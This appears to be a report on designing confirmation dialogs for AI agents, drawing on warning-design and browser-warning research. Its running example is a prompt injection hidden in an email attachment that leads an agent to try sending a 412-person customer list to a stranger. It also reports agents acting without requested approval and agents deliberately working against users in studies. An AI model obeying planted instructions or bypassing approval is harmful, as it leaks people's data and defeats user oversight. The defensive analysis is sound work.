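# Designing confirmation dialogs for AI agents: showing untrusted origins and who would receive the data

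## What a confirmation dialog for an agent has to achieve

A confirmation dialog is a screen that pauses an AI agent before it acts so that the user can allow or refuse the action. An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by operating other software to send email, open web pages, edit files, run commands or make payments. Each of these operations is a tool call, in which the model generates a request to run one tool with particular arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient, a text and an attachment. The dialog appears after this request and before the tool runs.

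*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent is running. None of the 21 offered users trust labels, which record how far the source of a piece of data can be trusted. The usual confirmation dialog therefore asks users to approve an action without giving them an easy way to tell who or what prompted it.

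### Prompt injection and borrowed authority

Agents make ordinary mistakes, and a dialog can catch some of those. The harder problem is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in content it reads as if they came from the user. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI describes it as a kind of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation. The attack is possible because the user's request, an email and the email's attachment all reach the model as text. Michael and Roesner (2026) write in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". Developers have defences, but OpenAI expects to keep strengthening them for a long time and compares the problem to online scams.

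A stranger's text can do little damage by itself. Someone who writes to a company asking for its customer list will normally get no answer. But an agent that reads the same request can open the company's files and send mail from the company's address.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) adopts a "Rule of 2" that began in browser security. Under this rule, an agent should never process unchecked input, have access to sensitive information and act automatically all at once. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that replies to email. If the agent reads unchecked mail and can also open sensitive files, a human has to supervise its actions. A confirmation dialog is the common form of that supervision. If the user clicks "Allow" without learning what is about to happen, the agent in practice has all three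 properties again.

### The customer list

This report uses one example throughout. A user at a small firm receives an email from a supplier about a late payment and tells the agent to answer it. The attached document contains a paragraph with a request to send the firm's customer list to a given address. The agent reads the document, mistakes the request for part of its task, and proposes to send `customers.csv`, which holds the names and phone numbers of 412 customers, to that address.

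The AEPD describes attackers hiding instructions in PDF files, emails and web pages so that a model reads them without a person seeing them, for instance as white text on a white background. A user who opened such a document to check could find nothing odd in it.

Now the dialog appears: "Allow the agent to send an email?"

The question is perfectly accurate. It also fits the reply about the late payment, which is the email the user is waiting for, so even an attentive person has good reason to say yes. Missing from it are:

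- the recipient's address, and whether the firm has ever written to it before;
- the attachment, with the number of people in it and the kind of data about them;
- the fact that both the address and the idea of sending the file came from the attached document;
- any sign that the user's request, to answer an email about a payment, did not call for a customer list;
- the fact that nobody can call the file back once it has gone;
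- what happens on refusal, in particular whether the supplier still gets a reply.

The dialog can take the recipient and the file name directly from the arguments of the tool call. The origin of the address is harder to show, because the system can do so only if it has kept a record of provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what it was made from.

### Who caused this, and who learns what

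Most of the missing facts concern either untrusted origins or disclosure scope. An untrusted origin is a source of data or instructions that neither the user nor the system vouches for. Disclosure scope means which data would leave, who could then read it, and for how long.

In the example, the user knows the supplier, but nobody vouches for the contents of the attached document, so the address and the request have an untrusted origin. The customer file has a trusted origin because the firm compiled it. A single tool call can thus combine trusted and untrusted parts, and labeling the whole action "untrusted" would hide the difference. The disclosure scope is 412 names and phone numbers, available to whoever controls the mailbox at that address and to anyone they pass the file to, for as long as a copy exists.

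An instruction can come from an untrusted source without causing a harmful disclosure, and a harmful disclosure can happen without an untrusted source. If the user had told the agent to send the list to the firm's accountant but mistyped the address, the instruction would have come from a trusted source, and a stranger would still have received 412 phone numbers. If the document had asked only for a one-line acknowledgement, an untrusted source would have caused an email that disclosed almost nothing. A dialog that showed only origins would warn about the acknowledgement but not the mistyped address. One that showed only recipients and data would let an attentive user catch the mistyped address, but in the original case it would not indicate that nobody at the firm had thought of sending the list.

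### The conditions of meaningful consent

A confirmation dialog has to do more than display these facts. A click on "Allow" is meaningful consent only if the user noticed the dialog, read it, understood what the request would do, believed what the dialog said, based the decision on it, and could have refused without undue difficulty.

Most of the chain comes from research on physical warnings, such as the labels on chemicals and machinery. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) sets out the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, and the warning has to pass through the stages of attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it can affect the receiver's behaviour. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and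 Wogalter) describes a later version that separates switching attention to the warning from keeping it there, and also includes the receiver's personal characteristics and surroundings, such as poor lighting or other people.

The computer scientist Lorrie Faith Cranor adapted the model to computer security in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, turning its stages into questions a designer can ask wherever a system's security depends on a person. The table lists the conditions alongside both models and gives one way each condition can fail in the running example.

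| Condition | Stage in Mayhorn and Wogalter | Cranor's question, in short | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user notices the dialog | Attention switch | Do users notice it? | It opens behind the window the user is working in |
| The user reads it | Attention maintenance | Do they attend long enough to take it in? | It is the ninth prompt of the morning, and the user clicks by reflex |
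| The user understands it | Comprehension and memory | Do they know what it means and what to do? | The user takes "an email" for the payment reply |
| The user believes it | Beliefs and attitudes | Do they think it accurate and worth their attention? | Every earlier prompt was harmless, so this one must be too |
| The user acts on it | Motivation, then behaviour | Are they motivated and able to act, and does the act succeed? | The user has doubts but wants the matter closed before lunch |
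| Refusal is a real option | None | Only in part, under capabilities | Refusing ends the whole task, and the supplier gets no answer |

Cranor added two factors to C-HIP that are important for agents. The first is capability. People sometimes fail because the task is beyond them, as when a password policy requires them to memorise random strings. Similarly, even a careful user couldn't tell from "Allow the agent to send an email?" that the address came from text a stranger wrote. The second is interference, which covers attackers who block, fake or alter the message before it reaches the user. Attackers rarely tamper with a manufacturer's warning label, but they may well tamper with an agent's dialog, especially if the agent writes the explanatory text itself after reading a malicious document.

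Cranor acknowledges that the framework is a checklist. Cranor deliberately kept the relations between its parts vague, users may skip or repeat steps, and whether security engineers find it useful was left to later work. It is useful for suggesting where a dialog might fail, but experiments are needed to measure how often real dialogs fail at each point.

Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning include a signal word such as DANGER or CAUTION, a description of the hazard, the consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. Each part should be explicit. "Severe lung injury can result" works better than telling people that they could be injured. For the customer list, the equivalent would be to say that an unknown recipient will have the phone numbers of 412 customers, rather than that the action "may share data". But people don't read a description that is too long, and the designer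 can drop any part that the rest of the message makes obvious. Much of the evidence for being explicit comes from how dangerous people judged a hazard to be or how carefully they said they would act, and less of it from what they did. The evidence also comes from products with a known hazard.

An agent's confirmation dialog has no single correct response, unlike a chemical label that tells the reader to put on a mask. Most of the emails an agent proposes to send are fine, and the user should approve them. Cranor uses *warning* for a message that tells people to act at once to avoid a hazard, and *notice* for one that gives them information to judge something for themselves. The agent dialog is closer to a notice in content, since the system usually cannot determine whether the action is harmful, but it interrupts people the way a warning does. If every request looked like a warning, users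 would learn that the look means nothing. Cranor cautions that frequent interruptions over minor risks lead people to ignore similar messages about serious ones.

Cranor's first recommendation is to keep people out of the loop wherever software can decide as well as they can. Wang and colleagues argue that this has a limit for agents, because only the user knows what the user wants. The request "Answer this email" does not settle whether the supplier should have the customer list, and no model can work out a fact that nobody has given it. Their supporting argument, that so many companies have independently chosen to ask the user, is weaker. It may show only that asking is easy to build, and they also complain that constant prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". But the argument from missing information holds. The user knows whether the firm shares its customer list with suppliers,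 so the dialog has to add what the system can determine, which is where the address came from and what is in the file, before the user decides.

### Consent in the legal sense

The requirement that refusal be a real option has a counterpart in data protection law, though not among the stages of C-HIP. Chapter I of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, by which that person agrees, through a statement or a clear affirmative action, to the processing of their personal data.

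The four adjectives can be turned into design requirements with help from the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the European Union's text. "Informed" means that people know at least who is responsible for the processing and what it is for. "Unambiguous" rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. Consent is not "freely given" if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under the recitals, it is also presumed not to be free if separate operations call for separate consents but the person can only accept them together. This last idea also bears on "specific", and it is the most useful one for the running example because the user should be able to approve the reply to the supplier and refuse the attachment. The recitals also say that an electronic request should be clear, concise and "not unnecessarily disruptive", which is a reason against printing every known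 fact in the dialog.

Legally, though, the test mostly does not apply to the click in the example. Under the GDPR, consent must come from the people the data describes, here the 412 customers, and an employee who presses "Allow" cannot consent for them. The firm would need the customers' consent or another legal basis, such as a contract that makes the disclosure necessary. The click is at most the firm's internal authorisation. If a private person sent an address book to a cousin, the regulation would not apply to that person, because it exempts purely personal or household activity, but it would still apply to companies that provide the means for the processing. The test does apply directly when a company relies on consent to process the user's own data, for example when a service asks whether it may pass the user's home address to another business.

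The AEPD nonetheless suggests controls that require an express action by the user before an agent sends data to third parties or in bulk. Sending the customer list would qualify on both counts. The AEPD also warns organisations against placing all responsibility on the user or human supervisor when the system's design is at fault. The ICO, the British regulator, similarly states in its *Tech futures* report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. A firm that loses its customer list this way therefore cannot expect the employee's click to relieve it of responsibility.

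### Why a browser warning is a poor model

Designers often look to browser warnings about dangerous websites as a precedent. Cranor describes how Firefox refused to load a suspected phishing page unless the user clicked a link to override the warning. An agent's dialog is similar, but its user knows far less than the browser user does. The browser user chose to visit the page, by typing an address or following a link, and remembers why. The warning is about the user's own next step. Someone who overrides it sees the page and can still notice something wrong and leave before typing a password.

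The user of an agent did not choose the step and may never have seen the recipient's address or opened the document. Once the user clicks, the email is sent, and no further page gives them a chance to reconsider. Cranor uses the design theorist Don Norman's term "gulf of evaluation" for the difficulty of telling what state a system is in after acting on it. With an agent, the user has this difficulty before the action too, and the dialog may be their only way to see what the agent is about to do.

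Sometimes an agent acts without showing a confirmation dialog at all. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, they found no way to approve or deny actions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, though other parts of the product required permission for this. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. The browser's developer console showed that the software had marked the request as requiring no approval. An ordinary user would have had no reason to open the console, and would have assumed from the lack of a dialog that the agent had done nothing that needed one. Creating a draft is much less serious than sending out a customer list, however, and these products change quickly.

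## What earlier security warnings show about attention and understanding

Researchers have studied browser warnings for two decades, in one case with data on more than 25 million warnings, though these warnings may be a poor model for an agent's dialog. These studies, and others on phone permissions and consent forms, measure whether people notice a message, understand it, or comply with it by doing what its designer wanted. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but many people comply with warnings they have barely read.

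### Noticing

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) tested warnings about phishing, in which a fraudster imitates a trusted website to collect passwords. They invited 60 people in Pittsburgh to a study they described as being about online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them an email that imitated one from the shop and linked to a fake login page. The Firefox 2 warning and the stronger of two Internet Explorer 7 warnings interrupted participants and required them to choose an option. The milder Internet Explorer warning was a small box that participants could only dismiss. A control group saw no warning.

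| Warning | Participants | Saw it | Read it in full | Understood its meaning | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, mild | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 10 | – | – | – | 9 |

The mild warning did no better than no warning, largely because people missed it. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone typing when it appeared closed it with their next keystroke. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once, and two never knew there had been a warning.

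An agent's confirmation dialog stops the task, so it should avoid this failure. But the interrupting warnings show that reading, understanding and heeding a warning are only loosely connected. All 20 Firefox users turned back, although only 13 had read a warning in full and 17 could explain what it meant. Two Internet Explorer users thought the site was broken, so they closed the window, returned to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times. They never read the warning, but it still protected them because closing the window was the safe choice.

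The groups were small, and participants were assigned to them by the browser they already used, so differences between the users may partly explain the gap between Firefox and Internet Explorer. Another result is more worrying for anyone who wants to show where an instruction came from. When Egelman and colleagues asked 25 participants how the fake links had reached them, only three realised that the emails came from someone unconnected with Amazon or eBay. Of the people who heeded the warnings, 32% believed they would lose their orders, because the emails had threatened this. They accepted that the website was dangerous but still trusted the email that sent them there. Similarly, a user could refuse to send the customer list but still believe the rest of the supplier's document.

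People notice even less when the screen is a routine step. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the page that Android phones then showed before installing an app. It listed what the app could use, such as contacts or text messages, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. Of 308 Android users who answered an online survey in September 2011, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

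People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched people install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the 24 whose attention they could classify, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but ignored it, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who ignored it said they used to look.

### Understanding

The Android survey also tested whether people understood the permissions. Each respondent saw three permission labels and chose what each one allowed an app to do. Among the 302 who answered all three questions, 21% of the answers were right, and eight people (2.6%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Still, the errors were serious. The "Full Internet access" permission lets an app send data to its developer's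 server, but only 41% of those who saw the label chose that option, and a third said they didn't know.

Large headings misled many people about what the small labels beneath them meant. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money". Almost as many respondents thought this let the app charge purchases to their credit card (32%) as thought it let the app place calls (35%).

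In the interviews, Felt and colleagues asked 25 people to explain the permissions of an app they had recently used. Even with a familiar app, participants explained an average of 39% of the permissions correctly. Nine of the 25 correctly answered whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. To know that an app *cannot* do something, a person has to know all the Android permissions, 134 at the time, and notice that the relevant one is missing. The prompt "Allow the agent to send an email?" similarly leaves the user to work out whether that includes attaching files.

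Felt and colleagues recommended describing risks instead of technical resources, so "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan". They also recommended hiding permissions that could do little harm, but they had not tested either change. People could act on a permission without understanding it. Five of the 25 participants could give details of an app they had rejected because of its permissions. Two of those five did very badly on the comprehension test, and one of the two explained no permission correctly.

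### Complying

For years, laboratory studies suggested that most people ignored browser warnings. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) studied certificate warnings, which a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has made a mistake in setting it up. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports the study's results for 100 participants, who saw these warnings while looking up information. On their bank's website, 90% continued past the warning in Firefox 2, 55% in Firefox 3 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's site, the figures were 95%, 60% and 100%.

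When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt therefore measured ordinary browsing. In the spring and early summer of 2013, they recorded 25,405,944 warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who shared usage statistics. They calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings after which the user continued to the page.

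| Warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unconfirmed certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings but clicked through Chrome's certificate warning. The explanations Akhawe and Felt considered for this exception are useful for designing agents' confirmation dialogs.

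Firefox required three clicks to continue past a certificate warning and Chrome required one, but the extra clicks probably had little effect. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks, 84% made the third. For warnings about malicious sites, Chrome required more clicks, yet its users continued more often than Firefox users. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as necessary, so a second "Are you sure?" may do little in an agent's dialog.

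Part of the 37-point gap in click-through rates came from which decisions each browser counted. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's faulty certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behaviour gives a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users continue to some important sites, such as PayPal, where they would probably have been most careful. That block could account for up to 15 points of the gap. An "always allow" button would distort an agent's approval rate the way Firefox's remembered decisions did.

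The warning's wording may matter too. Chrome named the specific fault in the main warning, and its click-through rate ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an unknown issuer. Firefox named the fault only in the last of its dialogs, where between 78% and 88% of users confirmed, whatever the fault was. Akhawe and Felt conclude that the Firefox dialog explained the faults badly. Another possible reason is that the people who reached it had already clicked twice to continue, and many had presumably made up their minds. Almost nobody opened the optional explanations. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and none in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details".

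A user's history with a site also affects whether they heed a warning. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues studied Chrome's malware warnings in *Your Reputation Precedes You* and found that people consistently heeded them on sites they had never visited. This is fairly sensible, because people have reason to doubt a warning about a site that has always worked for them, but not about one they don't know.

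Click-through data don't record why people clicked, and an action that looks cautious is sometimes an accident. Yang, Chen and colleagues gave participants a browser extension that warned about phishing, then led them to fake survey pages. Almost everyone who saw the warning entered a wrong password, as a suspicious person might do to test a site. Interviews afterwards revealed that only one had done so on purpose.

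### When people comply without understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Chrome's designers later rewrote the browser's certificate warning to help people understand the threat. They based the new warning on the research literature and tested it with short surveys and a field experiment. Most people still did not understand the threat, but nearly 30% more of all users turned back. The team attributed this increase to "opinionated design", a layout that makes the safe choice look like the obvious one.

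This is a success for a browser, because a person who follows the design blindly will nearly always do the right thing. Akhawe and Felt note that the lists of phishing and malicious sites are almost never wrong, so ideally almost no one would click through the warnings. Even for certificate warnings, where false alarms are common, they wanted users to turn back every time and browser makers to remove the false alarms.

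An agent's designer can't rely on layout alone to stop harmful actions. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times, and 98 of the requests are harmless. A layout that halves approvals across the board will stop one harmful action and 49 harmless ones. A layout that makes "Allow" the obvious choice will let the harmful actions through along with the rest. To block only the two harmful requests, the user has to understand the requests well enough to tell them apart.

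Checking whether this is happening requires two measurements. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that people approve, and the *legitimate approval rate* is the share of harmless requests that they approve. A good dialog lowers the unsafe approval rate without changing the legitimate approval rate.

### Forcing attention to the important field

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues measured both rates. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to review three browser games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's site, which showed an imitation of a Windows dialog. In one experiment, 2,277 people saw an offer to install software. Some saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft Corporation" and others as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

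The researchers tried several ways of drawing attention to the publisher's name. One showed the name in black text on yellow. Others blocked the "install" button until the user had waited, dragged the mouse across the name, or typed it. The block appeared only when the user moved towards "install", so refusing was always quick. The best designs cut installations from the false publisher by up to half.

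In a second experiment, a game asked 573 people for permission either to store a website cookie or to open every file on the computer. The table gives the results for most of the designs.

| Design | Approved access to all files (unsafe) | Approved a cookie (legitimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |
| Black on yellow | 14 of 37 (38%) | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Moving highlight, 5-second wait | 10 of 37 (27%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
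| Moving highlight, 10-second wait | 7 of 37 (19%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
| Moving highlight, then dragging the mouse | 10 of 33 (30%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| Typing out the permission | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

The ten-second wait reduced approvals of the cookie almost as much as approvals of the files, so it led to few unsafe approvals mainly because people gave up. The yellow field left the widest gap between the two approval rates and added no delay. None of these results is firm, because each group had so few people. Only typing did significantly better than the plain dialog, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they were granting.

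With the plain dialog, 34 of the 41 people who gave away all their files could not afterwards pick out what they had allowed. The attention-forcing designs reduced this kind of mistake, but some people noticed a clue and misjudged what it meant. In the first experiment, 31 of 96 participants installed the software from "Miicr0s0ft" even though they had to type the name to do so, and 23 of the 31 could identify it later. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the odd spelling and installed the software anyway often said their antivirus software would protect them.

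### Habituation

Everyone in those two experiments saw the dialog once, but an agent's user sees it many times and pays less attention to it as a result, an effect called habituation.

In the study by Egelman and colleagues, people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. Half the participants shown Internet Explorer's interrupting warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those shown Firefox's. Many in the Internet Explorer group had probably seen a different warning, because the browser used a similar page for expired certificates. One participant said it "Looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore". Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked past the most common certificate error fastest, about half of them within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

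People can carry habits over to a dialog they have never seen. In 2010 Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell published *Trained to Accept?*, a field experiment in which they varied a consent dialog for some 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed more often the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which people usually accept without reading. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made them agree less often. People would bring the same habit to a new agent dialog with a grey box and an "Accept" button.

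One remedy is to keep changing how the warning looks. Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues tested this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings partly recovered between days but fell over the week, and it fell less when the warnings varied in appearance. The team then ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones. People heeded both fixed and changing warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller for the changing ones, and this advantage lasted until the experiment ended. An earlier experiment by Kim and Wogalter, which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe, suggests that the benefit is lost if the variation stops. A new design revived people's alertness, but they were habituated again when the old design returned.

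Another remedy is to force attention, and the third experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues gave different results from the first two. They paid 872 people to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first, the highlighted field showed only a count of the dialogs answered so far, and only the "Yes" button worked. After two and a half minutes in most groups, the field changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The researchers recorded whether each person obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared.

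With the plain dialog or the yellow field, at most 20% of people responded at once, and around 60% never responded. The designs that blocked the button got between 44% and 74% to respond at once, and the one that required typing did best. The yellow field had seemed effective when people first saw it, but it lost nearly all its value within minutes. The researchers also checked whether the plain and yellow groups did worse only because they had seen more dialogs. Cutting the practice to 22 dialogs for some of them, about as many as people with the blocking designs saw, barely changed the result.

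Blocking the button also became less of a burden with practice. People needed a median of 37 seconds to work out the mouse-dragging design the first time and under five seconds later on. The test shows that these designs withstand fast repetition, but it lasted one five-minute session and the dialogs carried no risk, so it is unclear whether the designs would still work after a month in an office. The results for the blocking designs may also be inflated, because people whose usual button stops working have a reason to try the other one.

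Habituation, too, is only a partial explanation for how people respond to warnings. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings in the field*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring them, depending on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. This is consistent with the fact that most people see browser warnings only occasionally and that designers had spent a decade improving them. People may also misreport their own inattention, since someone who clicks by reflex can still give a reason when asked.

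### Timing and form

Android's designers asked for permissions at installation because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to press "OK". Felt and colleagues found that people dismissed the installation page just as readily. The page also appeared before people could see what any permission was for, which they can see when a request appears during use.

*How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* (Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn) reviews recent experiments on when and where phishing warnings should appear. Petelka and colleagues found that a warning beside a suspicious link works better than a banner at the top of the email, and Greco and colleagues recommend showing the warning after the user has seen the email's content. An agent's confirmation dialog could similarly mark the recipient's address itself instead of adding a general caution at the top.

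In a long experiment with over 14,000 participants, Lain and colleagues found that detailed warnings protected people no better than brief ones. Few people open optional details, so designers have to choose the few most important facts and show them in the dialog itself.

Pham and colleagues showed 18 people different phishing warnings and asked them to think aloud. Depending on when a warning appeared, participants stopped worrying about the link and became suspicious of the app that displayed the message, which they feared was invading their privacy. A study of 18 people can't show how common this reaction is. But an agent's dialog that lists who wrote which document and how many phone numbers a file holds also reveals how much the system has read, and some users may react to that rather than to who would receive the data.

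### What should carry over to agents

The findings about attention should carry over best to agent dialogs, because they depend little on the subject of the message. People will still skip text behind a link, read a large heading rather than the small print, and treat a dialog like whatever it resembles. They will notice a highlight less the more often they see it. Cranor's caution about frequent interruptions therefore applies here too. High-risk requests also need a dialog design that routine ones never use.

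The low click-through rates for malicious-site warnings are a less reliable guide to how people will respond to an agent's requests. Those warnings were almost always right, and people who turned back usually lost access to only one page. An agent's requests are more likely to be false alarms, and refusing one can lose the user more than a page. Chrome's certificate warning is a closer comparison because it also produced false alarms and repeated prompts, and people usually continued past it.

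Forcing users to pay attention may also achieve less in agent dialogs than it did in the experiments. Typing out "Miicr0s0ft" helps because the misspelling is the clue. A user who types out the address from the supplier's document doesn't learn who owns it or who proposed it. Any delay has to direct the user's attention to a fact that would change the decision. The findings on browsing history suggest that one such fact is that the firm has never written to this address before.

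An Android app requests the same permissions from everyone, so a few knowledgeable people can warn the rest. Six of the 25 people Felt and colleagues interviewed had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. An agent's user lacks this protection because a request to send `customers.csv` to a stranger appears only once, on that user's screen, where nobody else will see it.

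## How people respond to agents' permission prompts

In 2026, researchers and companies began to publish measurements of how people answer agents' permission prompts. The largest set comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, an agent for programmers. Claude Code does much of its work through shell commands, typed instructions that can read, change, delete or send files. In manual mode, it asks the user before running them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

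### What a high approval rate can prove

A 97% approval rate does not by itself mean that people have stopped reading. The overall rate mixes the legitimate approval rate with the unsafe approval rate, in proportion to how common harmful requests are. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, then:

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × legitimate approval rate + *h* × unsafe approval rate

When harmful requests are rare, the overall approval rate is almost the same whether people catch all of them or none. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that people approve 97% of the harmless ones. The overall rate is 96.9% if they catch every harmful request and 97.0% if they catch none. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret, because the rate would go up if the agent made fewer bad requests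 or if users became more careless.

Claude Code also shows users plans for whole tasks, and they reject 39% of those, so many people evidently read them. But a plan describes the work in ordinary language before any of it has happened, and a user may reject one because another approach seems better. Perhaps few of these rejections have anything to do with security. The contrast with commands suggests that people use their judgement when asked to approve something they have an opinion on. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they would spot a malicious step in a plan.

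Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules cover anything run through Python, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% covers only the requests that users still saw, much as Firefox's click-through rate left out the certificates its users had already accepted.

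### One dangerous command

To test whether people catch harmful requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

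Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated review, in which a model decides instead of the user, and the model blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, and both missed 110.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Research on habituation would predict this difference. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

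The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something. The artificial setting may also have made them less careful, as it did some participants in the laboratory studies of browser warnings. However, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also does not report how often they approved legitimate requests, so it is unclear whether those who stopped the command had recognised it as harmful or were refusing many requests.

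The company also had an interest in the result, since it announces in the article that automated review will replace manual approval as the default on most plans. Despite the headline figures, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier post, it calls switching to automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, though only a minority of the testers can have been doing that.

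Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. These users had their own files at stake, but they had chosen which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

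The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But automated review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For example, an agent that could not open `customers.csv` while answering the supplier could not send the file, whatever the user clicked.

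### Warnings that something may be wrong

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether a warning helps people notice that an agent is working against them. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI daily or often. Each person completed three of nine realistic tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering email. In every task the agent did something against the user's interest, for instance by distorting a ranking or leaking personal information. Each participant had one of three warnings:

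- a one-time notice at the start, similar to a cookie banner;
- a persistent reminder, which was an icon and a short warning next to each of the agent's answers;
- an interrupting alert, which opened when the agent produced something suspicious and stopped the work until the user acknowledged it.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. With the one-time notice, 8.6% said they had noticed something, compared with 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer could also correctly describe what had gone wrong: 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of people remembered seeing the one-time notice.

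The share of people who correctly described the problem is a better measure than the share who noticed it. Li and colleagues counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing, and an alert that opens over suspicious output already signals that something is unusual. Even with the alert, more than four in five people could not say what the problem was.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Li and colleagues give two inconsistent sets of group sizes. Their description of the method lists 101, 103 and 99 people in the three groups, while their results list 183, 60 and 60. If the second set is right, the difference between the reminder and the alert is three people.

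The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticed with the one-time notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

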